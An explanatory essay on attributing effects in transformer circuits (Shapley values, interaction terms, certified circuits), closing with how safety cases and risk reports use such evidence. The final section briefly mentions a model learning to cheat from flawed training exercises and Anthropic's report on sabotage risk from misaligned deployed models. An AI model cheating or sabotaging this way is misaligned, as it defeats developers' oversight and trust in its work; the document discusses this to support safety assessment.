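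The two methods disagree on terms such as x₁²·x₂, and transformers contain many functions that aren't simple products. A threshold can also stop the straight-line contributions from adding up to the full effect. If the earlier feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives 0.4 from each of two sources, its activation rises from 0 to 0.8 when both are present, so the Shapley value gives each source 0.4. Along the straight line, the slope is 0 until the input reaches 0.5, 62.5% of the way, and 1 after that, so each source gets 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. These contributions total only 0.3 because the slope doesn't capture the jump of 0.5 at the threshold.

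### Query, key and value

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, used the Shapley value to divide an attention head's importance among its query, key and value. Each of the three can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are eight combinations. If S with a subscript is the head's importance when only the listed parts are clean, the query's contribution is

φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

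Saurez and colleagues measured importance by how far the head's output moves in a chosen direction, not by the change in the logit difference. To get that direction, they ran each of the two candidate answers alone through the model and took the difference between the resulting vectors. Only the head has to be recalculated, so the eight combinations take little compute.

For a numerical example, suppose the attention weight in our head rises from 0.2 to 0.8 only if both the query and the key are clean. The value rises from 1 to 5 when it is clean. The output is then:

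| Clean parts | Output |
|---|---|
| None, query only, or key only | 0.2 |
| Query and key | 0.8 |
| Value, alone or with one of the others | 1.0 |
| All three | 4.0 |

The query contributes ⅙ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 3.0 = 1.1. The key also contributes 1.1, and the value contributes the remaining 1.6 of the total 3.8.

In GPT-2 small, Saurez and colleagues found that the query dominates in name movers and the key dominates in S-inhibition heads. The name-mover result fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-inhibition heads steer name movers by changing their queries.

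Saurez and colleagues then used these shares as weights when scoring the edges into each head. On indirect object identification, the distance between their circuits and the full GPT-2 small was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for edge attribution patching, with or without averaged gradients. A distance of 0.06 is respectable for a method that uses no gradients and ignores layer normalisation, but the result depends on the whole procedure, so it doesn't show whether Shapley weights are better than other weights.

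### Averaged gradients on edges

EAP-IG uses the straight-line path to score a circuit's edges. Hanna and colleagues mix the clean and corrupted token embeddings in five proportions, compute the gradients at each mixture, and average them. This takes about five times as much computation as using one gradient.

On a task that asks which country a capital belongs to, circuits from averaged gradients were at least 0.2 more faithful than those from simple gradients at every circuit size. On a task about years, the gain was about 0.1. Simple gradients failed on subject-verb agreement partly because they gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP.

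However, EAP-IG scores don't divide the total effect exactly, because the embeddings move in a straight line but later activations generally don't. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, a component computes u = x², and the output is y = u². The edge from u to y carries the whole effect, so it should score 1. But the slope of y with respect to u is 2u, which equals 2α² at a point α along the line and averages ⅔. Since u changes by 1, the edge also scores ⅔. An exact calculation would weight each slope by how fast u is changing at that point, which gives 1. EAP-IG is therefore better suited to ranking edges than to measuring their shares of the effect.

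### Orders that respect cause and effect

The Shapley value gives every order the same weight, including orders that make little sense. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training set that contains both an original item and a copy of it. The copy comes before the original in half of the orders, and in those it gets credit for information that came from the original.

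Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced in 2020, use only orders in which causes come before their effects. This restriction seems natural for a transformer, where information flows from earlier layers to later ones. The result then depends heavily on how later components are allowed to respond to earlier ones. Suppose that head A can affect the output only through head B, and that the total effect is 1.

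| Treatment of B | Orders | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at its corrupted value until its turn | Any | 0 | 1 |
| Recomputes when A changes | Average of both | ½ | ½ |
| Recomputes when A changes | A always first | 1 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same two heads, so a rule about cause and effect determines the answer only after the researcher decides what to recompute.

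Lee and colleagues combine fixed rules about which player must come first with adjustable weights for the rest. A player with a larger weight tends to come later. For two players A and B that may come in either order, the probability that A comes last is

λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

where λ is the weight. A's contribution is its solo effect plus this probability times the interaction term. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

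They suggest varying one player's weight to see how much its credit changes. With L9H9 and its bypass as the two players and the corrupted prompt as the starting point, L9H9's credit would fall from 2.575 to 0.294 as its weight rose. This range shows how much the credit depends on the order, which the single average of 1.43 would hide.

Another approach gives credit to edges instead of components. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods for data whose causal structure is known. One, Shapley Flow, assigns credit to whole routes from the sources to the output, and each edge receives credit from the routes that use it. Sun and colleagues object that this assigns all original influence to features with no incoming edges. In their data, a feature in the middle of the graph can also vary for reasons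 unrelated to the features that feed into it.

This objection matters less for a transformer, since its components compute everything from the tokens and the fixed weights. Sun and colleagues object to asymmetric Shapley values for a different reason. A feature that must come first gets no credit for working together with later features, even if it also affects the output directly. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats each edge as a player, so a feature's direct edge to the output can come before or after the edges from its descendants.

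Computing DAG-SHAP exactly takes exponential time, so Sun and colleagues sample edge orderings that respect the graph. In GPT-2 small, switching all the edges one at a time would take more than 32,000 forward passes for one ordering on one prompt. An experimenter would probably have to group edges or start from a small candidate circuit.

### Three mechanisms with the same average

Even with unlimited computation, the Shapley value would leave out information that a circuit claim often needs. Suppose components A and B have a total effect of 1. Both might be necessary, as in an AND gate, either alone might be enough, as in an OR gate, or each might add half. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each component in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

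| | Both necessary | Either suffices | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Effect of B alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Interaction term | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Loss from removing A only | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Removing A destroys the behaviour in the first case, does nothing in the second and halves it in the third, but the Shapley values are the same in all three. Straight-line attribution also gives one half to each component in every case if we write the gates as the functions x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂.

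Real heads show the same problem. The following figures average the noising and denoising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, treating each head and its bypass as two players:

| Head | Group | Average | Loss from removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.31 | −0.47 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.27 | 0.54 |

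Removing L3H0 lowers the logit difference by about half a point, while removing L9H6 raises it by almost as much, even though the averages make the three heads look about equally important.

Shapley values unavoidably lose information. Ten components form 1,023 non-empty sets, each with its own value of v, and the Shapley calculation reduces these to ten numbers. Many different mechanisms must therefore have the same Shapley values. Some economists have responded by measuring the interactions themselves. *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* (2022) proposes three ways to do this for incomes that come from several sources.

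### Splitting and merging players

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one player. In the attention head, the value v gets 2.0 of the 3.8 when the attention weight is a single player, but only 1.6 when the query and key are separate players. The head's output is the same in both calculations, so v's share falls from 53% to 42% only because the analyst split the attention weight into two players.

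A split can also raise another player's share. Suppose A and B are both necessary, so each gets one half. If we replace B with two parts that are both necessary, A's share falls to one third. If we instead replace B with two copies, either of which is enough, A's share rises to two thirds, because A now completes the mechanism in every order except the two in which it comes first. Larger transcoders often split one feature into several, so another feature's credit could rise or fall when a researcher changes the dictionary size.

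Sastre and Trannoy (2000), in *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, measured how much this matters in practice. They divided the Gini index of British household income in 1995 among earnings, capital income and transfers such as pensions and benefits. They tried two baselines for removing an income source, either setting it to zero for everyone or giving every household the average amount from that source. These resemble replacing a head's output with zero or with an average.

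| Separate income sources | Transfers' share of inequality, zero baseline | Transfers' share of inequality, average baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Market income, transfers | 47.2% | 5.5% |
| Earnings, capital income, transfers | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Wages, self-employment, capital income, transfers | −2.5% | 4.1% |

With the zero baseline, transfers go from explaining nearly half of inequality to slightly reducing it when other income is split into earnings and capital income and nothing else changes. With two sources, transfers come first in half of the orders and last in the other half. With three, they come second in a third of the orders, so the average also includes cases where households have transfers and earnings but no capital income, or transfers and capital income but no earnings.

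The baseline had an even larger effect on earnings, which made up 72% of household income. With income split into three sources, earnings accounted for 24.9% of inequality under the zero baseline and 83.6% under the average one. Sastre and Trannoy prefer the average baseline because its results are more stable and because it removes the inequality of a source without removing the income itself. Their argument is reasonable when decomposing income inequality, but it doesn't necessarily apply to attention heads.

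One remedy for the grouping problem is the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. If we put the query and key in one group, v gets 2.0 again and the query and key get 0.9 each. Splitting one group further can't change the contribution of any other group. Sastre and Trannoy also tried a nested version, which first divides the total among the groups, then calculates the contributions within each group separately and spreads any remainder equally among its members.

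These two methods give each group the same share but can divide that share differently among the group's members. For British incomes with the average baseline, earnings accounted for 83.1% of inequality under the Owen value and 89.0% under the nested version, while capital income accounted for 11.4% and 5.5%. Sastre and Trannoy prefer the nested version because it avoids combinations they find hard to interpret, such as earnings and transfers without capital income.

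Both methods still require someone to choose the groups. Pensions and unemployment benefits could belong with other transfers, or with wages, because workers earn them through past employment. In the British data, their contribution ranged from −1.8% to 3.8% depending on this choice. Researchers could similarly group a transformer's heads by layer or by function, but grouping them by function assumes part of the circuit they are trying to establish.

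### Predicting what a change will do

The problem goes beyond interactions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for moderately rich classes of models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the total. Straight-line attribution and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear. Neural networks easily satisfy the richness condition.

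An example with one cause shows why. Compare the functions

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 4x − 3x²

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives x a contribution of 1 in each. But near the input, raising x slightly increases f and decreases g, so we can't use the contribution to predict whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

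The same trick works in a model with many causes. The difference between the two functions, 3x − 3x², is zero at both the baseline and the input. Adding it to any model doesn't change any Shapley value or straight-line contribution for this input and baseline, but it lowers the slope with respect to x at the input by 3. Other multiples change the slope by other amounts, so a cause with a positive contribution can have any slope.

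The theorem shows that attributions can fail within a broad class of models. They may still be useful for a particular trained model if it behaves more simply, but the four axioms can't guarantee that it does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model directly. A circuit researcher who wants to know the effect of halving a head's output should therefore halve it and measure the result.

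A defender of averaging can reply that an average is meant to summarise how much a component adds across many situations, without favouring any component, and not to predict the effect of an intervention. Audoly and colleagues similarly distinguish a variable's Shapley contribution to the variance a regression explains from its partial R². Partial R² compares the regression with and without that variable while keeping all the others, so it measures the effect of removal, but the partial values don't add up to the total.

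*Null importance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a feature's average contribution from what the full model loses when only that feature is left out. If two features carry the same information, each can have a positive average contribution even though the model loses nothing when only that one is left out, and both measurements are correct.

This reply is convincing when the task is to divide something fairly, such as revenue among the people who produced it. It is weaker for circuits, because fairness doesn't apply to attention heads and people usually read a circuit claim as a statement about what would happen if someone changed the model. An average can still describe roughly how an effect is spread over layers or groups of heads, provided that readers don't take a share of 30% to mean that removing that layer or group would reduce the effect by 30%.

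### Choices that come before the average

The four axioms determine the shares only after a researcher has defined v. Doron-Arad and Mossel make this limit precise for intellectual work that someone could have produced in several ways. Euler derived the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … from Newton's identities, and a later proof used the Pythagorean theorem. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit for Euler's derivation may also depend on the later proof.

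Under the four axioms, credit must equal the Shapley value for the route that the creator actually took, so it can't depend on the alternatives. The proof splits the value function into one part for the actual route and another for all the alternatives. The alternatives contribute nothing to the total for the actual route, so efficiency gives everyone zero credit for them. Additivity then leaves only the credit for the actual route. The result still allows alternatives to be included when defining the value function.

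Backup components raise the same issue. If other heads recompute during patching, a backup can respond to the loss of a name mover, which changes v and therefore the Shapley values. If the experimenter freezes those heads, v doesn't reflect their ability to take over, and averaging over more orderings doesn't change that.

Averaging over all orders removes one arbitrary choice, the order in which a given set of components changes. The experimenter must still choose the components, how to group them, the baseline, and which parts of the model may recompute. A straight-line path requires the same choices, and it can divide the effect differently from the Shapley value even when those choices are identical.

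## Reporting quantities that do not depend on the order

Averaging over orders gives each component one share, but a different average would give different shares. An experimenter can avoid choosing an average by reporting quantities that are the same in every order. The table lists four kinds of these quantities, with the number of patched runs each needs for n components, or n groups of components, on one pair of prompts.

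| Quantity | Patched runs | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Joint effect of a named set | 1 | Baseline, and which other components may recompute |
| Full list of interaction terms | 2ⁿ − 1 | The same, plus the choice of components and the starting run |
| Total across a cut | 1 | The pair of prompts |
| Smallest and largest contribution | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 | Baseline, recomputation and choice of components |

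### The joint effect of a set

When an experimenter patches a whole set of heads in one run, the result is the same whichever head they list first. The joint effect of removing a set S is

e(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

where Y(∅) is the logit difference in the clean run and Y(S) is the logit difference when the heads in S take their corrupted values and everything else recomputes. To measure restoration, the experimenter starts with all the heads corrupted and releases those in S, so that they compute from the clean prompt again.

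The GPT-2 knockouts in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measure joint effects, which were 4.75 for the 26 circuit heads, 1.44 for the other 118 and 3.68 for all 144. Removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52 before rounding. Removing the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, so they switch from favouring the right name to favouring the wrong one. This may happen because John occurs twice in the sentence, and heads that respond to any name could favour John unless the circuit corrects for the repetition.

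Redundancy makes a cross-interaction positive, not negative. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, the effect disappears only when both are removed, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. In GPT-2 the cross-interaction is negative because the joint loss is smaller than the sum, as happens when two components depend on each other. Part of the circuit's effect therefore depends on heads that the published circuit leaves out.

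Faithfulness is also based on a joint effect, so it doesn't depend on an order, but it does depend on the baseline. The circuit keeps 61% of the total effect when the heads outside it are set to their values on a corrupted prompt, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues found using averages.

### The full list of interaction terms

Measuring more sets shows which components interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the joint effect of any set C divides exactly into single effects and interaction terms:

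e(C) = Σ e(M) + Σ x(T)

The first sum covers each component M in C, and the second covers every subset T with at least two members. For two and three components, the terms are

x(A, B) = e(A, B) − e(A) − e(B)

x(A, B, D) = e(A, B, D) − e(A, B) − e(A, D) − e(B, D) + e(A) + e(B) + e(D)

The signs alternate in the same way for larger sets. The proof is to add up all the terms and collect the signs in front of each joint effect. If C has k components outside a smaller set R, the signs in front of e(R) add up to (1 − 1)ᵏ = 0, so everything cancels except e(C).

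The list is unique once the experimenter has fixed the components, the baseline and the starting run. There are 2ⁿ − 1 joint effects and 2ⁿ − 1 terms (counting the single effects), and each list determines the other. The free-trade example is small enough to show in full:

| Packages | Term (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −6,611 |
| 2 | −13,994 |
| 3 | 13,134 |
| 1 and 2 | 3,886 |
| 1 and 3 | 4,802 |
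| 2 and 3 | −4,154 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 685 |

These seven terms add up to the total of −2,252, and they give the results for all six orders. The orders differ only in how they assign the shared terms, each of which goes to whichever of its packages comes last. In the order 3, 2, 1, for example, package 2 gets its own −13,994 plus the −4,154 it shares with package 3, or −18,148.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a dividend as the extra benefit that the members of a set produce together, beyond what they produce alone or in smaller groups. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits John Harsanyi with proving in 1963 that the dividends add up to the total.

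*Learning to Understand* (2024) derives the same numbers through the Möbius transform, which writes any function of sets as a weighted sum of "unanimity" functions. Each unanimity function equals 1 when every member of a particular set is present and 0 otherwise. These functions form a basis, so only one choice of weights reproduces the original function, and those weights are the dividends.

The single effects and the interaction still depend on the starting run. Suppose a behaviour of size 1 needs both A and B. Removing them from the clean run gives single effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1. Restoring them in the corrupted run gives single effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of +1. Both sets of numbers describe the same four runs, but a reader who doesn't know the starting run could mistake the interaction for its opposite.

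The full list for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small is far too long to compute. The pairs would take 10,296 patched runs per prompt, and the triples another 487,344. *Learning to Understand* proposes computing only the largest interactions, which works if most of the others are negligible. Another option is to treat the seven published groups as seven players and the remaining heads as an eighth, so that a complete list needs only 255 patched runs per prompt. This list would show how the groups interact, but not how heads interact within a group.

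### What pairs of components reveal

Pair terms can test a claim about how components depend on one another. In the published account of GPT-2's circuit, S-inhibition heads use information from the heads that detect the repeated name, so removing either should make the other matter less. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a detection head, and every term was negative. The term with the largest magnitude was −0.503, for L8H6 and L5H5. Removing L5H5 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.08, but removing it after L8H6 lowers it by only 0.58.

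The S-inhibition heads have the opposite relationship with the negative name movers, with positive terms for all eight pairs. Removing L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 has already been removed.

The same test showed a gap in an account of another GPT-2 task, choosing an end year later than the start year of a war. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. In a pure chain, removing one MLP should make the later ones matter less, so the pair terms should be negative. Four of the six pairs among the first four MLPs had negative terms. But MLP2 had positive terms with both MLP1 and MLP3, which suggests overlapping functions. Removing MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107,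 about a quarter more than the sum. The signs stayed the same under a second baseline.

### Totals across a cut

A cut is a set of components or connections that every route from the input to the output passes through. Giving everything in the cut its corrupted value produces the same output as running the corrupted prompt. The joint effect of any cut therefore equals the total effect.

The simplest cut is the whole residual stream between two layers, at every token position. Patching it should give the same total at every depth, so comparing totals across depths is an easy way to find errors in the patching code.

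The 144 heads of GPT-2 small also act as a cut in this experiment. The two prompts differ only in their names, so both end in the same token, and only attention heads can carry information about the names to that last position. The MLPs there compute from what the heads deliver, so they don't need separate patching, and 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. Information can also pass through the 118 heads outside the circuit, so the 26 circuit heads are not a cut, and their joint effect can be larger than the total.

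Cuts also help avoid double counting. S-inhibition heads affect the answer largely by changing what the name movers do, so adding the effects of the two groups counts some of the same information twice. An experimenter can safely add contributions across a cut only if each route crosses it once. In the four-node attribution graph, for instance, the strengths of the paths through any such cut add up to 1.

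The total effect doesn't determine the share of each member of the cut. Sun and colleagues describe Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value as methods that assign credit at each cut, and both need a rule for sharing interactions. The final residual stream is a partial exception, because the logit difference is linear in the stream if the experimenter holds the last layer normalisation's scaling fixed. Each component's direct contribution, which excludes its effect on later components, is then the same in every order.

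### The smallest and largest contribution

An experimenter can also report how far a contribution varies across the possible orders. For the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the ranges are:

| Group | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 2.24 | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | −1.08 | 1.44 |

The circuit's contribution is positive in both orders and always larger than that of the other heads, so a researcher can report both facts without choosing an order. But whether the other heads help or hurt depends on the order, and so does the circuit's 61% share of the effect. These ranges come from switching each group as a block. They could be wider if the experimenter switched heads individually, mixing the two groups.

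The ranking of contributions can be the same in every order even when the sign of one contribution changes. In the trade example, package 1 contributes a loss in some orders and a gain in others, but in all six orders package 3 contributes the most to North American welfare, followed by package 1 and then package 2.

The maxima of the ranges add up to at least the total, because in any one order the contributions add up to the total and none exceeds its own maximum. For GPT-2, the maxima add up to 6.19 and the minima to 1.16, while the total is 3.68, so neither set can be read as shares of the total. Sun and colleagues object that MCI, an attribution method that scores each feature by its maximum contribution, doesn't capture the right causal contribution. A maximum is more useful when a researcher reports it with the minimum.

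Finding an exact range can require every set, as the full list of interactions does. Sampling random orders is cheaper, but it may miss the extremes and make a contribution look more stable than it is. If components interacted only in pairs, there would be a shortcut:

largest contribution of i = e(i) + all positive pair terms that include i

smallest contribution of i = e(i) + all negative pair terms that include i

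The shortcut can fail badly in a real circuit. L8H6 has a single effect of 1.21, and its pair terms with the nine detection heads add up to −1.61. The shortcut would put its smallest contribution at −0.39 or lower, meaning that the head hurts the right answer once the detection heads are removed. Its contribution seems more likely to fall to about zero, because several detection heads supply the same signal and L8H6 can lose that signal only once. Including terms for three or more heads would correct the estimate.

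### Scoring sets and pinning backups

A large model has too many sets of components to measure them all, so some methods choose which sets to measure and use their joint effects to rank components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to stop backup components from compensating.

The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only when Suzy throws.

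The experimenter removes a set of heads and pins some later components, called witnesses, to their clean values so that they can't respond to the removal. In GPT-2 small, scoring heads alone ranked the backup name movers above the primary ones, with noising effects of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the primary name movers. With witnesses, the backups scored 0.60 and the primary name movers 1.16. When the experimenter removes a single head and pins every later head, the measurement amounts to path patching directly to the output.

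The researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, so they average over many combinations of removed heads and witnesses and call the result the witness-integrated set effect. None of the joint effects in the average depends on order, but the average depends on how often the method draws each combination. Like the Shapley value, it therefore involves a choice of weights.

JuntaLearner, the search method built on this idea, learns which sets to draw:

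1. Every head starts with the same score. The program adds random noise to the scores and selects the k heads with the highest results.
2. It patches those heads together, pins any witnesses, and measures the fall in the logit difference. It repeats this for several sets.
3. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. It lowers k and continues. In GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1.

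Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and the later, smaller sets help separate the important heads from the rest. The final ranking uses gradients recorded throughout the search, adjusted to keep any one draw from dominating. The researchers describe these adjustments as engineering choices not required by the theory.

The JuntaLearner evaluation covers five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, it measures the loss from removing the circuit and a specificity score that subtracts the average damage to other tasks. The scores below average over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and higher is better.

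| Method | Loss from removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the settings that scored best on each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than noising heads one at a time. It was much faster on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where its slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

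These results support scoring sets more than they support pinning. Starting with large sets improved all three scores in every model, compared with scoring single heads throughout. Pinning all the eligible components lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. None of the three standard settings pins anything. The tests may partly explain the lower scores, because they let all the other components recompute, whereas pinning ranks components as if the backups couldn't respond.

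The researchers also ran JuntaLearner, untuned, on MIB, a public benchmark for locating circuits. It beat Matryoshka Attribution on removal and specificity, but which method did better on faithfulness depended on the summary measure. Matryoshka Attribution led on a measure that rewards circuits for exceeding the full model's performance. On one that penalises any departure from the full model, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0.

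### Bounds from compact proofs

Every quantity so far depends on the baseline. A proof can avoid this by assuming the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove statements of the form

accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

A program calculates b from the model's weights, and a proof shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The program uses the explanation to skip calculations, and gives the unexplained parts whatever values would lower the model's accuracy most. A poor explanation makes b low, but b still can't exceed the true accuracy.

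The researchers trained 151 transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The head attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copied what it attended to.

| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
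| Check the model's three paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It uses a mathematical property of attention to show that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on many others. The shortest proofs need more of the explanation and lose more accuracy, because they replace parts of the model with simpler approximations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the approximation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a model, whatever method produced it.

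The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors compound. The researchers could approximate one important matrix closely, but when they approximated each of the matrices that form it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A proof has to allow for errors that reinforce one another unless someone can show that they don't. A language model with dozens of layers, MLPs and layer normalisation would have many more places where errors could reinforce one another.

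### Circuits with provable guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves statements about the circuit itself, using software that can verify a neural network's behaviour over a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network and checks whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. A proof can cover small changes to an image. It can also cover a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit, which makes the result less dependent on a single baseline.

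They compared certified circuits with circuits that an ordinary search had checked only on sample images. The table shows how many of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to those images.

| Task | Components | Ordinary circuits that passed | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
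| Recognising digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second, but all four networks are tiny vision models, and each certificate covers small changes to only three images. Certifying a range of replacement values took about 90 minutes for the object network, and the resulting circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components on average. Because these circuits contain nearly the whole network, their guarantees are of little help in understanding how it works.

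Hadad and colleagues also clarify what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose that a network computes

output = r(x) − r(x) + x

where two separate components each compute r(x), which equals x for positive inputs. Removing any one of the three components changes the output, so a search that tests them singly keeps all three. Yet removing both copies of r(x) changes nothing. The researchers prove that a greedy search avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. GPT-2's circuit doesn't meet this condition, since a smaller set without the negative and backup name movers came closer to the full model than all 26 heads did.

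Even when the condition holds, different search orders can return different minimal circuits, but the size of the smallest faithful circuit doesn't depend on the order. To find it, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal breaks every circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection of components that meets this requirement is a lower limit on circuit size. If they find only some of the blocking sets, the limit is still valid but may be too low. The researchers tested this on the digit network with blocking sets of up to three components, and some circuits from the greedy search matched the limit.

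Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that the choice of components is stable when the prompts change. They run any circuit search many times, each time deleting a random part of the dataset, and count how often each component appears. If it appears in nearly every run, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it appears in almost none, they certify it as outside, and otherwise they make no decision. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

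r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the agreement required between runs and p is the probability of deleting each prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5, so protecting against five changes requires searches that each use about a tenth of the prompts and agree more than 95% of the time.

The method works on larger models than the verifier can handle because it only repeats an ordinary search. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, and the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. But the certificate covers only changes to the prompts. A search that always uses the same baseline and tests heads in the same order can return the same components every time, even if another baseline or order would select different ones. The certificate also gives no guarantee about the size of any component's effect.

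## Using a circuit claim in a safety argument

Proofs about circuits don't yet cover the models that AI companies train and release. The companies still have to decide whether each model is safe enough, and they increasingly set out their reasons in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to developers of the most capable models, who should be able to explain, before they develop or deploy a system, why it does not pose unacceptable risk.

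The main claim in a safety argument might be that a model is safe for a company's own staff to use. Narrower claims support it, and each needs evidence. A circuit claim would usually be one of these, so a reviewer has to check both that it is true and that it is strong enough to support the claim that depends on it.

### Safety cases in practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases. New capabilities add complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

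According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, under OpenAI's training safety guidelines a second team member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence.

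Under the guidelines, researchers should also trace the causes of serious incidents through targeted ablations (removing one suspected cause) or resampling. Interactions between causes can mislead them here too. If either of two flawed training exercises is enough to teach a model to cheat, the model will still learn to cheat when only one is removed, so an investigator who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

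Anthropic publishes risk reports with a similar structure. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by its deployed models was very low but not negligible, and published the report with an internal review and an independent one by the evaluator METR. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, the argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims. None of the eight is about a circuit. One is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely, and four weaker claims support it:

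- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models, makes it unlikely.

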